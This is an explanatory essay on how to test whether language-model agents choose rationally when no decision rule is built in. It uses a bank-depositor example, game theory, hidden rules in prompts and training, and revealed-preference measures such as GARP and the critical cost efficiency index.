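# How to test whether language-model agents decide rationally when no decision rule is built in

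## Language-model agents and the idea of a rational decision

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a description of a situation in text. A surrounding program treats the model's output as an action, such as a refund, a code edit, or a withdrawal from a bank. The model is a statistical model, fitted to a very large body of writing, that estimates which words are likely to come next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides the uses of such agents into two classes. Some agents assist people, in medicine or finance for example, and others interact with one another, often in simulations of human behaviour.

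In either use, people will want to know whether the agent chooses rationally. With older software agents, they could mostly find out by reading the code, because a programmer had written down the agent's decision rule. A language model has no such written rule, so researchers give it decisions to make and study its choices, much as economists and psychologists have long done with people. Researchers have also borrowed most of their standards of rationality from those fields.

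### From a prompt to an action

The text that goes into the model is the prompt. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, follow the calculation through with a toy customer-support agent. It has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

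probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The probability of looking up the order is 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.637 at 1, and 0.453 at 2, and the other three tokens share the remainder. The computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and most software always or almost always picks that token when the temperature is set to 0.

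A language-model agent's choice is usually a draw from a distribution, so a single run reveals little about that distribution. Temperature is one source of variation, and small numerical differences in the computation are another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these differences can change the order of token probabilities, especially for tokens of middling probability, while probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly move. If the same holds for choices, the differences would most affect agents that are close to indifferent between two options, which is where a careful tester would want to put them.

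Many agents produce written reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because every token the model generates becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an early demonstration from 2022, in which researchers added worked examples with intermediate steps to the prompt and accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 16% to 47%. Those scores are long out of date as a measure of ability, but the mechanism is the same today. However, the written reasoning is not necessarily a true account of what decided the answer.

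The last component is the program around the model, which engineers call the harness. It assembles the prompt, collects the reply, extracts an action from it and carries the action out. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent seems to remember yesterday's news only because the harness put it in the prompt. Hydari and Iqbal list the harness's rules for reading replies, its retries and its fallbacks among the things that can change an agent's behaviour. For example, if a program searches each reply for the word WITHDRAW and records "stay" otherwise, a rambling or broken reply that lacks the word counts as a decision to stay. A tester who looks only at the recorded actions will then mistake the program's default for patience in the model.

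### The depositor

Take a depositor with money in a bank that may fail. Withdrawing now pays 100. Staying pays 105 if the bank survives and 50 if it fails. Write p for the probability of failure. On average, staying pays

105(1 − p) + 50p = 105 − 55p

and this is more than 100 when p is below 5/55, or 1/11, about 9%. A depositor who cares only about the average sum of money (economists say "risk-neutral") should stay below that threshold and withdraw above it. Staying puts 50 at risk to gain 5, so the odds of survival have to be better than ten to one.

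There are two quite different ways to build an agent for this problem.

| | Rule-based agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | A number, p | The payoffs and some reports about the bank |
| What the designer supplies | "If p is above 9%, withdraw; otherwise stay" | A request to answer WITHDRAW or STAY |
| Where the threshold is | In the code | Perhaps nowhere |
| Same input twice | Same choice | Possibly different choices |

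*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the traditional agents of social simulation as a series of if-then statements or a simple optimisation, often based on what seemed sensible to the modeller. The rule in the middle column fits this description. People can object to such a rule, but they can also check it. This one is wrong only between 9% and 9.09%, because the designer rounded.

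The right-hand column is harder. The reports might be that the bank has sold bonds at a loss, that the regulator considers its capital adequate, and that people online are moving their savings. Nobody has told the agent what p is. Either something inside the model does the work of estimating p and comparing it with a threshold, or the answer arrives by some other route, and the word STAY looks the same in both cases. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, count it as a strength that these agents can act "without predefined explicit instructions". It is a strength, and it is also the reason that nobody can settle their rationality by inspection. (A designer can still slip a rule in through the prompt or through training, so the absence of code does not prove the absence of a rule.)

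Economists already use language-model agents as depositors. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulate bank runs in which a language model uses each depositor's information to decide whether to withdraw or stay, and can also write a post that other depositors can read. They chose a language model because hard-coded rules become brittle and arbitrary when agents must respond to rich descriptions and rumours, and they did not train it on data about runs. They then compared its behaviour with that of people in a laboratory experiment. This comparison is a sensible check for a simulation, but it measures likeness to humans, so an agent that panics exactly as people do would pass it and could still fail a test of rationality.

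### Terms from decision theory and game theory

*Utility* is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The basic rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The entry treats this as a normative theory, an account of how people should choose, and notes that classical economics often uses the same theory to describe how people do choose. Tests of agents easily mix the two uses. A test can describe whether an agent's choices fit the theory without assuming that the agent should follow it, but calling a misfit an error requires that assumption.

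Utility need not equal money. Suppose the depositor's utility is the square root of the payoff, a standard way to represent caution about risk. The utilities are then 10 for withdrawing, about 10.25 for staying with a bank that survives and about 7.07 for staying with one that fails, and the threshold drops from 9.1% to about 7.8%. At a failure probability of 8.5%, the risk-neutral depositor stays and the cautious one withdraws, and both maximise expected utility. A tester who marks the withdrawal as a mistake is assuming something about the agent's goals. The tester can avoid this by stating the goal in the prompt ("maximise the expected amount of money"), or can try to infer the agent's attitude to risk from its other choices. Even then, expected utility is open to dispute as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories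 of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility covers all rational preferences.

A *dominant action* is one that does better than every alternative whatever happens. If a failed bank still paid 101, staying would dominate withdrawing, and nobody would need to estimate p. With the actual payoffs, neither action is dominant.

So far we have treated the bank's failure as an outside event, but in a real run it depends on what other depositors do, which makes the decision a problem in game theory. Suppose there are two depositors, the bank survives only if both stay, and anyone who withdraws gets 100. A *best response* is the action with the highest expected utility given what the others do. If the other depositor stays, the best response is to stay (105 against 100), and if the other withdraws, it is to withdraw (100 against 50).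 A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which everyone's action is a best response to everyone else's. Both staying is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both withdrawing. Rajan and Ruaño start from the same logic in the Diamond–Dybvig model of 1983, the standard theory of bank runs. If depositors expect others to run, running becomes the best choice for each of them, even when the bank is not in obvious trouble. As before, a depositor should withdraw if they put the chance of the other's withdrawal above 1/11. We therefore can't score a withdrawal in this game as right or wrong without some idea of what the agent had reason to expect.

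The *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a different structure. Its name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, and the row player's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

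In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1. Unlike the prisoner, the depositor wants to match the other's choice.

This holds only if the numbers include everything the player cares about. A player who values the other's payoff as much as its own should add the two figures in each cell. Cooperating is then dominant, because it gives 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. A language-model agent that cooperates may have failed to see the dominant action, or may be pursuing a goal that the tester did not write down. Herbert Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product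 of Thought*, raised a deeper difficulty. When the right action depends on other people who are also trying to be rational, game theory offers many solutions and no single criterion that everyone accepts. Testers who use a game therefore have to state which criterion they are applying.

### A good choice and a good way of choosing

Much of what follows depends on a distinction that the economist Herbert Simon drew in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). He calls behaviour *substantively rational* when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions. His example is choosing the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Once the prices and requirements are fixed, there is one right answer, whether it is found by linear programming or by a lucky guess. Behaviour is *procedurally rational* "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", which in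 this example depends on how the diet was chosen.

Tests of agents usually apply Simon's idea of substantive rationality a little more loosely than he did. He held that people who do not know the future cannot be substantively rational about it and can only follow a rational procedure. A tester will normally judge the depositor's choice by the probability that the bank fails, so leaving the money in at a 5% risk counts as a good choice even if the bank then collapses. That seems right, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), which applies Simon's ideas to AI agents, likewise suggests that a decision may need to be judged by the information, time and resources the agent had when it made it.

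Suppose three agents all answer STAY at a failure probability of 5%. The first compares the payoffs. The second picks whichever option the prompt lists first, which here is staying. The third repeats the advice, common in writing about banks, that depositors should not panic. All three are substantively rational in this case, and they would get the same score on a test consisting only of this case. Simon gives the example of someone offered a quarter or a dime. It is easy to predict which coin they will take, but hard to learn anything from that choice about how they think.

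People's choices on harder problems reveal more about how they decide. Simon describes experiments in which people predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern, guess X about as often as it appears, and are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their procedure still makes some sense, because it might well beat always guessing X if the sequence had a pattern.

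The procedure therefore matters to anyone who will rely on an agent in new situations. If the payment for withdrawing now rises from 100 to 104, the threshold falls to 1/55, a little under 2%, and at a failure probability of 5% the right choice switches to withdrawing. The agent that compares payoffs will switch. The other two will still say STAY, and the person whose money is at stake could not have predicted this from their earlier perfect scores. Simon drew the same conclusion about people, arguing that outside the simplest situations we cannot expect to predict what they will do unless we know what information they have, how they represent it and what methods they have for working on it.

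People use language-model agents because the cases are open-ended, and no test can include every report that might be written about a bank. How an agent chooses therefore matters, unless it will only ever be given the cases it was tested on.

A test of a language-model agent must therefore establish whether the agent's behaviour meets a standard the tester has stated, whether it still meets that standard when the same payoffs and information are worded differently, and what produced the behaviour.

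## What counts as an encoded decision procedure

A decision procedure is encoded when the designer supplies a rule that maps information to action, whether in code, in the prompt or through targeted training. The designer includes everyone who shaped the agent for the task, including those who trained the model on similar decisions. Even a loose rule such as "withdraw more readily when the bank looks risky" counts, because it links apparent risk to withdrawal, although it does not settle any particular case.

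Payoffs and facts about the bank are not rules, because an agent could know all of them and still have to work out what to do. Goals are harder to classify. Here are four sentences that a designer might put in the depositor's prompt:

| Sentence in the prompt | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|
| "Staying pays 105 if the bank survives and 50 if it fails." | Settle on a goal, estimate p, find the threshold |
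| "Maximise the expected amount of money." | Estimate p, find the threshold |
| "Be more willing to withdraw when failure is likely." | Estimate p, settle how likely is too likely |
| "Withdraw if the probability of failure is above 9%." | Estimate p |

The last two sentences are encoded procedures. The goal in the second row is not, because it gives the agent a standard but no method for meeting it. If the payment for withdrawing rises to 104, as in the earlier example, an agent with the goal has to find the new threshold, while an agent with the 9% rule will keep applying the old one. A prompt that spelled out the whole calculation would still work after this change, but it would also be an encoded procedure, because the agent would only have to fill in the numbers. Stating a goal is fair when testing whether an agent can pursue it, but not when testing whether the agent would pursue it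 unprompted.

### Rules in the prompt and in the program

Rajan and Ruaño wanted to avoid hard-coded rules, but their prompts still contain rules. The prompt for a single bank lists "interpretation rules". Under these rules, the depositor is more likely to withdraw if the probability of default is high or rising, if neighbours are worried, or if many people withdrew in the last round. The depositor is more likely to stay if the probability is low, if few neighbours are panicking, or if the depositor tolerates risk well or distrusts social media. The prompt for several banks adds cutoffs for the probability of default. Rajan and Ruaño started their three banks at 1%, 3% and 5%, below the cutoffs for elevated risk.

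When these depositors withdraw as default becomes more likely, the obvious explanation is that they are following instructions. The comparison with a laboratory experiment is better evidence, because it used a separate prompt that described the payoffs and the effect of other people's withdrawals. With that prompt, the model moved towards the safer bank as the riskier one became more vulnerable, and it began to withdraw early mainly when vulnerability was high. Rajan and Ruaño tried adding worked examples to the prompt but dropped them because they made choices less sensitive to the situation, and because their content, order and phrasing were left too much to the researcher's discretion. The same objection applies to the interpretation rules.

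Another version of the simulation used a coded formula in place of the language model. The formula combines the bank's condition, social signals and recent withdrawals into a probability of withdrawing. It reproduced the main results, including the point at which trouble at one bank starts to bring down another. This is reassuring in a study of how panic spreads, but it also means we cannot infer from the overall pattern of failures how the depositors decide, or whether they do so rationally.

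Rajan and Ruaño's program also has the kind of default described earlier. It converts every invalid reply into "stay", which they list among their limitations. If one reply in ten is invalid and half of the valid replies are withdrawals, the recorded withdrawal rate is 45% instead of 50%. A constant error would be tolerable, but if prompts full of alarming posts produce more invalid replies, the error will be largest in a crisis.

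Discarding invalid replies has a different drawback, because it can bias the remaining sample. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in several economic games and excluded the 3.2% of replies that broke the required format. Some of those replies were invalid because they started with reasoning, so excluding them slightly favours answers given without reasoning. Reporting invalid replies as a third category alongside the two actions is safer.

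In other designs, the decision rule stays in code and the language model handles a smaller task. Thomas Schelling's segregation model puts agents from two groups on a grid, and an agent moves to a random empty cell if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) connects one of these agents to a language model. The language model receives a role, such as a member of the "Blue Team" who likes blue and no other colour, and a message from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". It adds each neighbour to a count of similar agents or a count of different ones. Ordinary code, without the language model, then divides the number of similar neighbours by the total number of neighbours and moves the agent if the result is below 0.7. An agent with five similar neighbours out of eight, a fraction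 of 0.625, therefore moves.

This agent still follows Schelling's decision procedure, and even its criterion of similarity comes from the role prompt, so the language model only reads the agent's neighbours. Two of the four models that Blando and colleagues tried were too unreliable even for that. With a model that passed their checks, the proportion of satisfied agents followed the same path as in the original simulation, but the computing took 8,917 seconds instead of about 2. This match is weak evidence that the model read the neighbours correctly, because one agent that misjudged every neighbour, on a grid of about 320 agents, would hardly have changed a proportion that the study estimated with a margin of several percentage points.

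A designer could build the depositor in the same way, with a language model that reads the reports and returns a value for p and a program that compares the value with 1/11. That might be a sensible product, but a test of it would measure how well the model estimates risk, not whether it can use the estimate sensibly.

### Personas

A persona describes the character that the agent should play. It can work as a rule, as "Blue Team" does, but it can also have surprisingly little effect. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Without a persona, the model cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, compared with 30% for human participants, and its rate barely changed when the payoffs did. Lu and colleagues then described the agent as purely self-interested, and separately as balancing self-interest against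 the question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions still cooperated at high rates, and neither responded to the payoffs as its description implied.

Nobody can tell how much a sentence in a prompt affects a model's behaviour just by reading it. Lu and colleagues accept that a more detailed prompt might have produced the behaviour they wanted, but say such prompts "effectively hard-code decision rules at inference time", that is, when the model answers.

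### Prompt tuning as hidden design

A designer can also supply a rule without writing one down. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) used agents as stand-ins for people to study cooperation on networks. The agents ran on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs shown earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1). The prompt told them to score as many points as possible, and they consistently defected on the first move. The researchers then added a sentence at the start of the prompt asking the model to consider the scenario and "act as if you were taking part in it". Cooperation on the first move rose to about 50%. They kept the sentence, for first moves only, because they expected some human-like players to start by trying to build trust.

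The researchers had an idea of the behaviour they wanted, tried various phrasings of the added sentence and kept one that produced it, so the 50% is partly their own choice. Somebody who read only the final prompt would find nothing to object to, because the added sentence does not mention cooperation, trust or payoffs.

The choice may have mattered a great deal. In one condition, agents also learned how often they and their neighbours had cooperated so far. When both rates were low and the last round had been mutual defection, agents cooperated in none of 100 runs. Had everyone defected on the first move, as the original wording would have led them to do, every agent would have been in exactly this position, and the network would probably have stayed there. With the added sentence, cooperation in this condition reached 88% by the final round. (Agents who saw only the last pair of moves cooperated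 49% of the time after mutual defection, so they could have recovered from a bad start.)

Chen and colleagues made a second change for a similar reason. When the prompt gave cooperation rates as numbers, the agents were too sensitive to thresholds, and a figure such as 70% could alone settle the choice. The researchers replaced the numbers with "Rarely" for rates below 33%, "Sometimes" for the middle range and "Often" for rates above 66%, but the thresholds remained. In one set of runs after mutual cooperation, the agents' cooperation rate jumped from 0% to 87% when a single label changed from "Rarely" to "Sometimes". A change in the record from 32% to 34% could now switch the choice because the researchers had set a boundary between those two values.

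Chen and colleagues reported these changes openly, and tuning was acceptable because they were building a simulation. The same tuning is a problem in a test of rationality. For example, a researcher could rewrite the depositor's prompt until the agent switched from staying to withdrawing at about 9%. The researcher would then have chosen the threshold, even though it wouldn't appear in the published prompt.

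### Training as encoding

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. After their persona prompts failed, Lu and colleagues used it to make a self-interested version of GPT-4o. They generated 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, calculated the choice that maximised expected payoff in each, and trained the model to reproduce the calculation as well as the answer. In one example, cooperating as first mover pays 81 if the other player cooperates and 34 otherwise, while defecting pays 90 or 38. The example assumes that the second player cooperates 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after defection:

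cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

The first mover should therefore cooperate. This is a complete encoded procedure, and the prompt in a later test need not include any of it.

Training cut the rate at which GPT-4o returned cooperation as second mover from 98% to zero. But the model did not learn quite the rule its designers intended. As first mover, it cooperated in every run under all six sets of payoffs tested, including one where its average stated beliefs about the other player imply an expected 27.5 points from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from the training examples, many of which had cooperation as the right first move. The model seems to have learned to open with cooperation as a habit, alongside or instead of doing the calculation.

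Reinforcement learning does not require worked answers. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the company Moonshot AI. The model played against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation paid 1 each, mutual defection paid 0, and if only one player defected, that player got 2 and the other lost 1. Each prompt received 16 attempts, and an attempt's score was its average result against the other 15. If k of the 16 attempts cooperate, the scores are

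cooperator: (2k − 17) / 15

defector: 2k / 15

A defector therefore scores 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than a cooperator in the same group, whatever k is. Training pushes the model towards defection until everyone defects and scores 0, although they would all score 1 if they cooperated.

Although the scoring contains no philosophy, training changed the model's stated philosophical views. The model became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory of rational choice. This theory counts only what an action brings about, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from the main rival theory to causal decision theory and 2 moved the other way. Before training, the model never agreed that it was irrational to cooperate with a copy; afterwards it agreed in 18 runs out of 20. The researchers designed the set-up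 to make the effect easy to observe, and they do not know how large it would be in the training of commercial models. Still, a tester who did not know the model's training history could easily conclude that it had arrived at causal decision theory by itself.

Training on one game can change how a model plays another, so testers need to check more than whether the training included the test game. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent. Although nobody had given the model a rule for dividing money, it then behaved more selfishly in other tasks, including the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split.

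### Does reading economics count?

Every large language model has trained on a good deal of economics, and one could argue that this too supplies a decision procedure. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues come close to this view in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They argue that people, like language models, act by completing patterns learned from their culture. One such pattern is to list the options, work out their consequences and take the option with the highest expected value. Certain communities teach and enforce this pattern. For example, an economist who ignores the axioms of expected utility theory will have trouble getting published. If a prompt states the goal of maximising quarterly profits and asks for the most effective action, a model trained on business and economics texts will continue with a profit-maximising strategy, even without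 a built-in utility maximiser.

The theory is hard to test because learned patterns could explain an irrational choice as easily as a rational one. Even if the theory is true, the learned procedure can still be correct. At a 5% risk of failure, staying yields 102.25 on average, regardless of who taught the agent to calculate it. But Leibo and colleagues undermine the assumption that a rational choice must come from either a programmer or the agent's own discovery.

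General training should not count as encoding under the definition used here, because nobody selected the texts to make a depositor choose a particular way. If training on economics texts counted, every language-model agent would have an encoded procedure, and the term would no longer distinguish one agent from another.

It is not always clear whether a model has an encoded decision procedure. Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, small OpenAI models trained for reasoning in science and programming. With no fine-tuning on games, these models almost never cooperated, except that they accepted offers in a bargaining game where refusing would have cost them money. An outsider cannot tell whether this behavior comes from general reasoning skill or from something closer to game theory in the training. The 2026 post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that seven models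 from seven companies gave the same answers to Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem, two puzzles about rational choice and belief that philosophers still dispute. It seems more likely that the models share sources, or similar later training, than that they reached the same positions independently.

### "No rule was in the prompt"

The argument that a model's rationality is its own because the prompt contained no decision rule depends on four premises.

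1. The prompt contained no rule for choosing.
2. The designers did not supply a rule by any other route.
3. The agent's choices met the standard of rationality.
4. If choices meet the standard and the designers supplied no rule, the choices come from the model's own reasoning.

A reader who has the complete prompt can check the first premise. The short version of the argument leaves out the second premise, and most of the cases above are counterexamples to that premise. The second premise is also the hardest to establish, because a tester who uses a company's model rarely knows how it was trained. The third premise can fail for mundane reasons. For example, if staying is the right answer in most of the test cases, a program that turns broken replies into "stay" will raise the score. The fourth premise is false as stated, since an agent can choose well by taking the first option listed or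 by recalling a textbook answer.

A defender could reply that it doesn't matter where a procedure came from, since an accountant's arithmetic is the accountant's own even though a teacher supplied it. This is a good reply, and it suggests a better definition, on which a procedure is the agent's own if the agent can apply it to cases its training did not cover, such as when the payment for withdrawing rises to 104. But then the evidence has to come from how the agent handles such cases, and leaving the rule out of the prompt is not enough. The first three premises support a more modest conclusion, that this model made choices that met the standard when its designers supplied no rule, which is still useful to anyone who plans to use the agent without one.

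### Deleting the rules one at a time

To check whether a prompt encodes a decision rule, testers can publish the full prompt and its history, delete each rule-like sentence in turn, and report what changes. In Rajan and Ruaño's single-bank prompt, the sentence saying that the depositor has no insurance is information and should be kept. The conditions for withdrawing and staying are rules, so a tester would run a fixed set of cases with the complete prompt, then rerun them with one condition removed at a time.

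A final version of the prompt should omit all the rules at once, because rules can duplicate one another. If the prompt says both "withdraw when the risk is high" and "stay when the risk is low", deleting either one may change nothing, since the other implies it. If withdrawals still rise with the probability of default when no rules remain, the agent did not need the rules to produce that pattern; if the pattern disappears, it depended on them.

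Chen and colleagues showed that a sentence with no rule in it can shift choices by 50 percentage points, so a tester should also try deleting or adding an irrelevant sentence to see how much any edit changes the choices. The tester also needs enough runs. With 100 independent runs per version and a withdrawal rate near 50%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so a change of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

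Deletion reaches only the rules that are in the prompt. The other routes need other checks:

| Where a rule can enter | What to publish | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The code between the model's reply and the recorded action | The same cases, with invalid replies counted separately |
| Prompt, including personas and goals | The full text that the model receives | Deletions, singly and all together |
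| Prompt tuning | Earlier versions and the reason for each change | New wordings by someone who has not seen the results |
| Training | The model version and any known training on similar decisions | The same test on the model before that training |

Outsiders often can't run the last check, because companies seldom release the earlier version of a model. The Kimi researchers could run it because they did the extra training themselves.

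### What the rules were for

Modellers have good reasons to want rules. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) shows what happens without them, using a thought experiment based on the Bass model of how a new product spreads. In the rule-based version, an agent may adopt the product each year because of advertising, with a small probability, or because of its neighbours, with probability q multiplied by the share of them who have adopted. If the advertising probability is 0.01, q is 0.15 and four of an agent's ten neighbours have the product, the chance that the agent adopts this year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.94, or about 7%. The modeller can change one number and calculate the effect. Doubling q, for example, raises the chance to about 13%.

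If language models that talk to their neighbours and then decide replace these agents, the modeller could put criteria in the prompt, such as the number of friends who have adopted and a maximum price. But then the conversations are pointless, and the simulation is just a slower rule-based model. Without the criteria, there is no q to adjust, so if the product spreads too fast, the modeller has to rewrite prompts, personalities or memory by trial and error. Zeng and colleagues regard this as a loss of experimental control. In tuning the prompt, a modeller who has removed the visible rules may well replace them with hidden ones. Blando and colleagues also point out that explicit rules let a reader inspect how agents decide and reproduce a run, while a language model adds random variation and errors.

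The dilemma is less severe in tests of a single decision. A tester can remove every rule from the depositor's prompt and still control the payoffs and the probability of failure, which should affect the choice. Repeated runs on a fixed version of the model deal with much of the random variation. The dilemma is harder to avoid in open-ended simulations, where it can be reasonable to keep the rules. Rajan and Ruaño wanted to know how connections between depositors spread a panic, which they can study with depositors who follow instructions. Their interpretation rules become a problem only if someone cites the simulation as evidence that language models reason well about bank runs.

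## Consistent choice as a standard of rationality

When the prompt contains no rules, the tester still needs a standard for scoring the choices. A single choice is hard to score because whether it is correct can depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Withdrawing a deposit at a failure probability of 8.5%, for example, is a mistake for someone who cares only about average money but correct for someone more cautious. The tester can avoid this problem by checking whether several choices are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent withdraws when the risk of failure is 5% and stays when it is 8%, with the same payoffs. No attitude to risk explains this. Anyone who prefers more money to less would rather stay at 5% than at 8%, so the agent has ranked withdrawing above the better gamble and below the worse one.

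An agent meets the standard of consistent choice if a single ranking of the options could have produced all its choices. The tester doesn't need to know the ranking.

### Revealed preference

Economists have studied people this way since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. In the usual experiment, a chooser has a budget, sees the prices of some goods and buys a bundle of them. The prices then change and the chooser buys again. Someone who buys one bundle when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one they bought.

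Write pₜ for the prices in round t, xₜ for the bundle bought in that round, and pₜ · xₛ for what the bundle from round s would cost at the prices of round t. Bundle xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ if

pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ

These comparisons can form chains. If xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, and xₛ to xᵣ, then xₜ is revealed preferred to xᵣ. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, is the condition that

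if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ

In words, a chooser who has revealed a preference for one bundle over another must never buy the other when the preferred bundle would have cost strictly less. Here is an agent that breaks the condition:

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
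| Round 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In round 1 the agent paid 10 for (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) for 8. In round 2 it paid 10 for (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) for 8. The two purchases reveal contradictory strict preferences.

One might wonder whether some unusual utility function could still explain these purchases. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, rules this out. For any finite set of purchases, the following are equivalent:

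1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ(pₜ · xₛ − pₜ · xₜ) for every pair of rounds.
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every purchase was the best affordable bundle.

One can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought in round t, and λₜ as the value of an extra unit of money in that round. For the agent in the table, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂). This is impossible because both λs are positive, so no increasing utility function fits the agent's choices.

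The requirement that utility be increasing matters, because a chooser who was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything. Concavity, which means roughly that extra units matter less and less, adds no restriction. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that if the purchases fit some utility function on which the chooser can always be made slightly better off, they also fit a concave one.

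### Measuring the size of a conflict

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. To measure how badly choices conflict, researchers most often use the *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI, which *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls the Afriat efficiency index. The tester picks a number e between 0 and 1 and compares two bundles only if the rejected one would have cost at most e times what the chooser spent:

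pₜ · xₛ ≤ e(pₜ · xₜ)

Lowering e removes comparisons, starting with those in which the rejected bundle cost nearly as much as the purchased one. The CCEI is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

In the example, a comparison counts if 8 ≤ 10e, which means e must be at least 0.8. If e is above 0.8, both comparisons are strict and they conflict. If e is exactly 0.8, both sides equal 8, so neither preference is strict, and GARP allows two bundles to be equally good. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

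The missing 0.2 matches the profit, as a share of sales, that a trader could make from the agent here. The trader could buy (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and sell it to the agent for 10 at the second, then buy (2, 4) for 8 at the second prices and sell it to the agent for 10 at the first. The trader would make 4 on sales of 20. Economists call such a scheme a money pump.

The CCEI depends only on the worst conflict, so an agent that makes this mistake once in 25 rounds gets the same 0.8 as one that makes it constantly. The Houtman–Maks index would distinguish the two agents because it is based on how many of the choices a tester can keep without any conflict. The CCEI can also miss a violation. Suppose the agent had bought 3⅓ of each good in round 2. That bundle costs exactly 10 at either set of prices, so GARP fails, but any e below 1 removes the tie and the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves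 that this problem has probability zero if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the agent always spends its whole budget.

### How often would a random chooser pass?

A perfect score on a consistency test is weak evidence of rationality if almost anyone would get one. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) recounts that in 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random along their budget lines, and that in 1987 Stephen Bronars used such consumers to measure the power of a test. Power here is the chance that random choices fail the test.

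The two-round test above has very little power to detect random choice. Suppose a random chooser spends a share s of the first budget on the first good, with every share equally likely. The resulting bundle, 10s units of the first good and 5(1 − s) of the second, would cost 5 + 15s at the second prices. This is less than 10 only if s is below 1/3, which happens with probability 1/3. By symmetry, the second purchase would have been affordable in round 1 with the same probability. A conflict requires both, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the random chooser passes 89% of the time.

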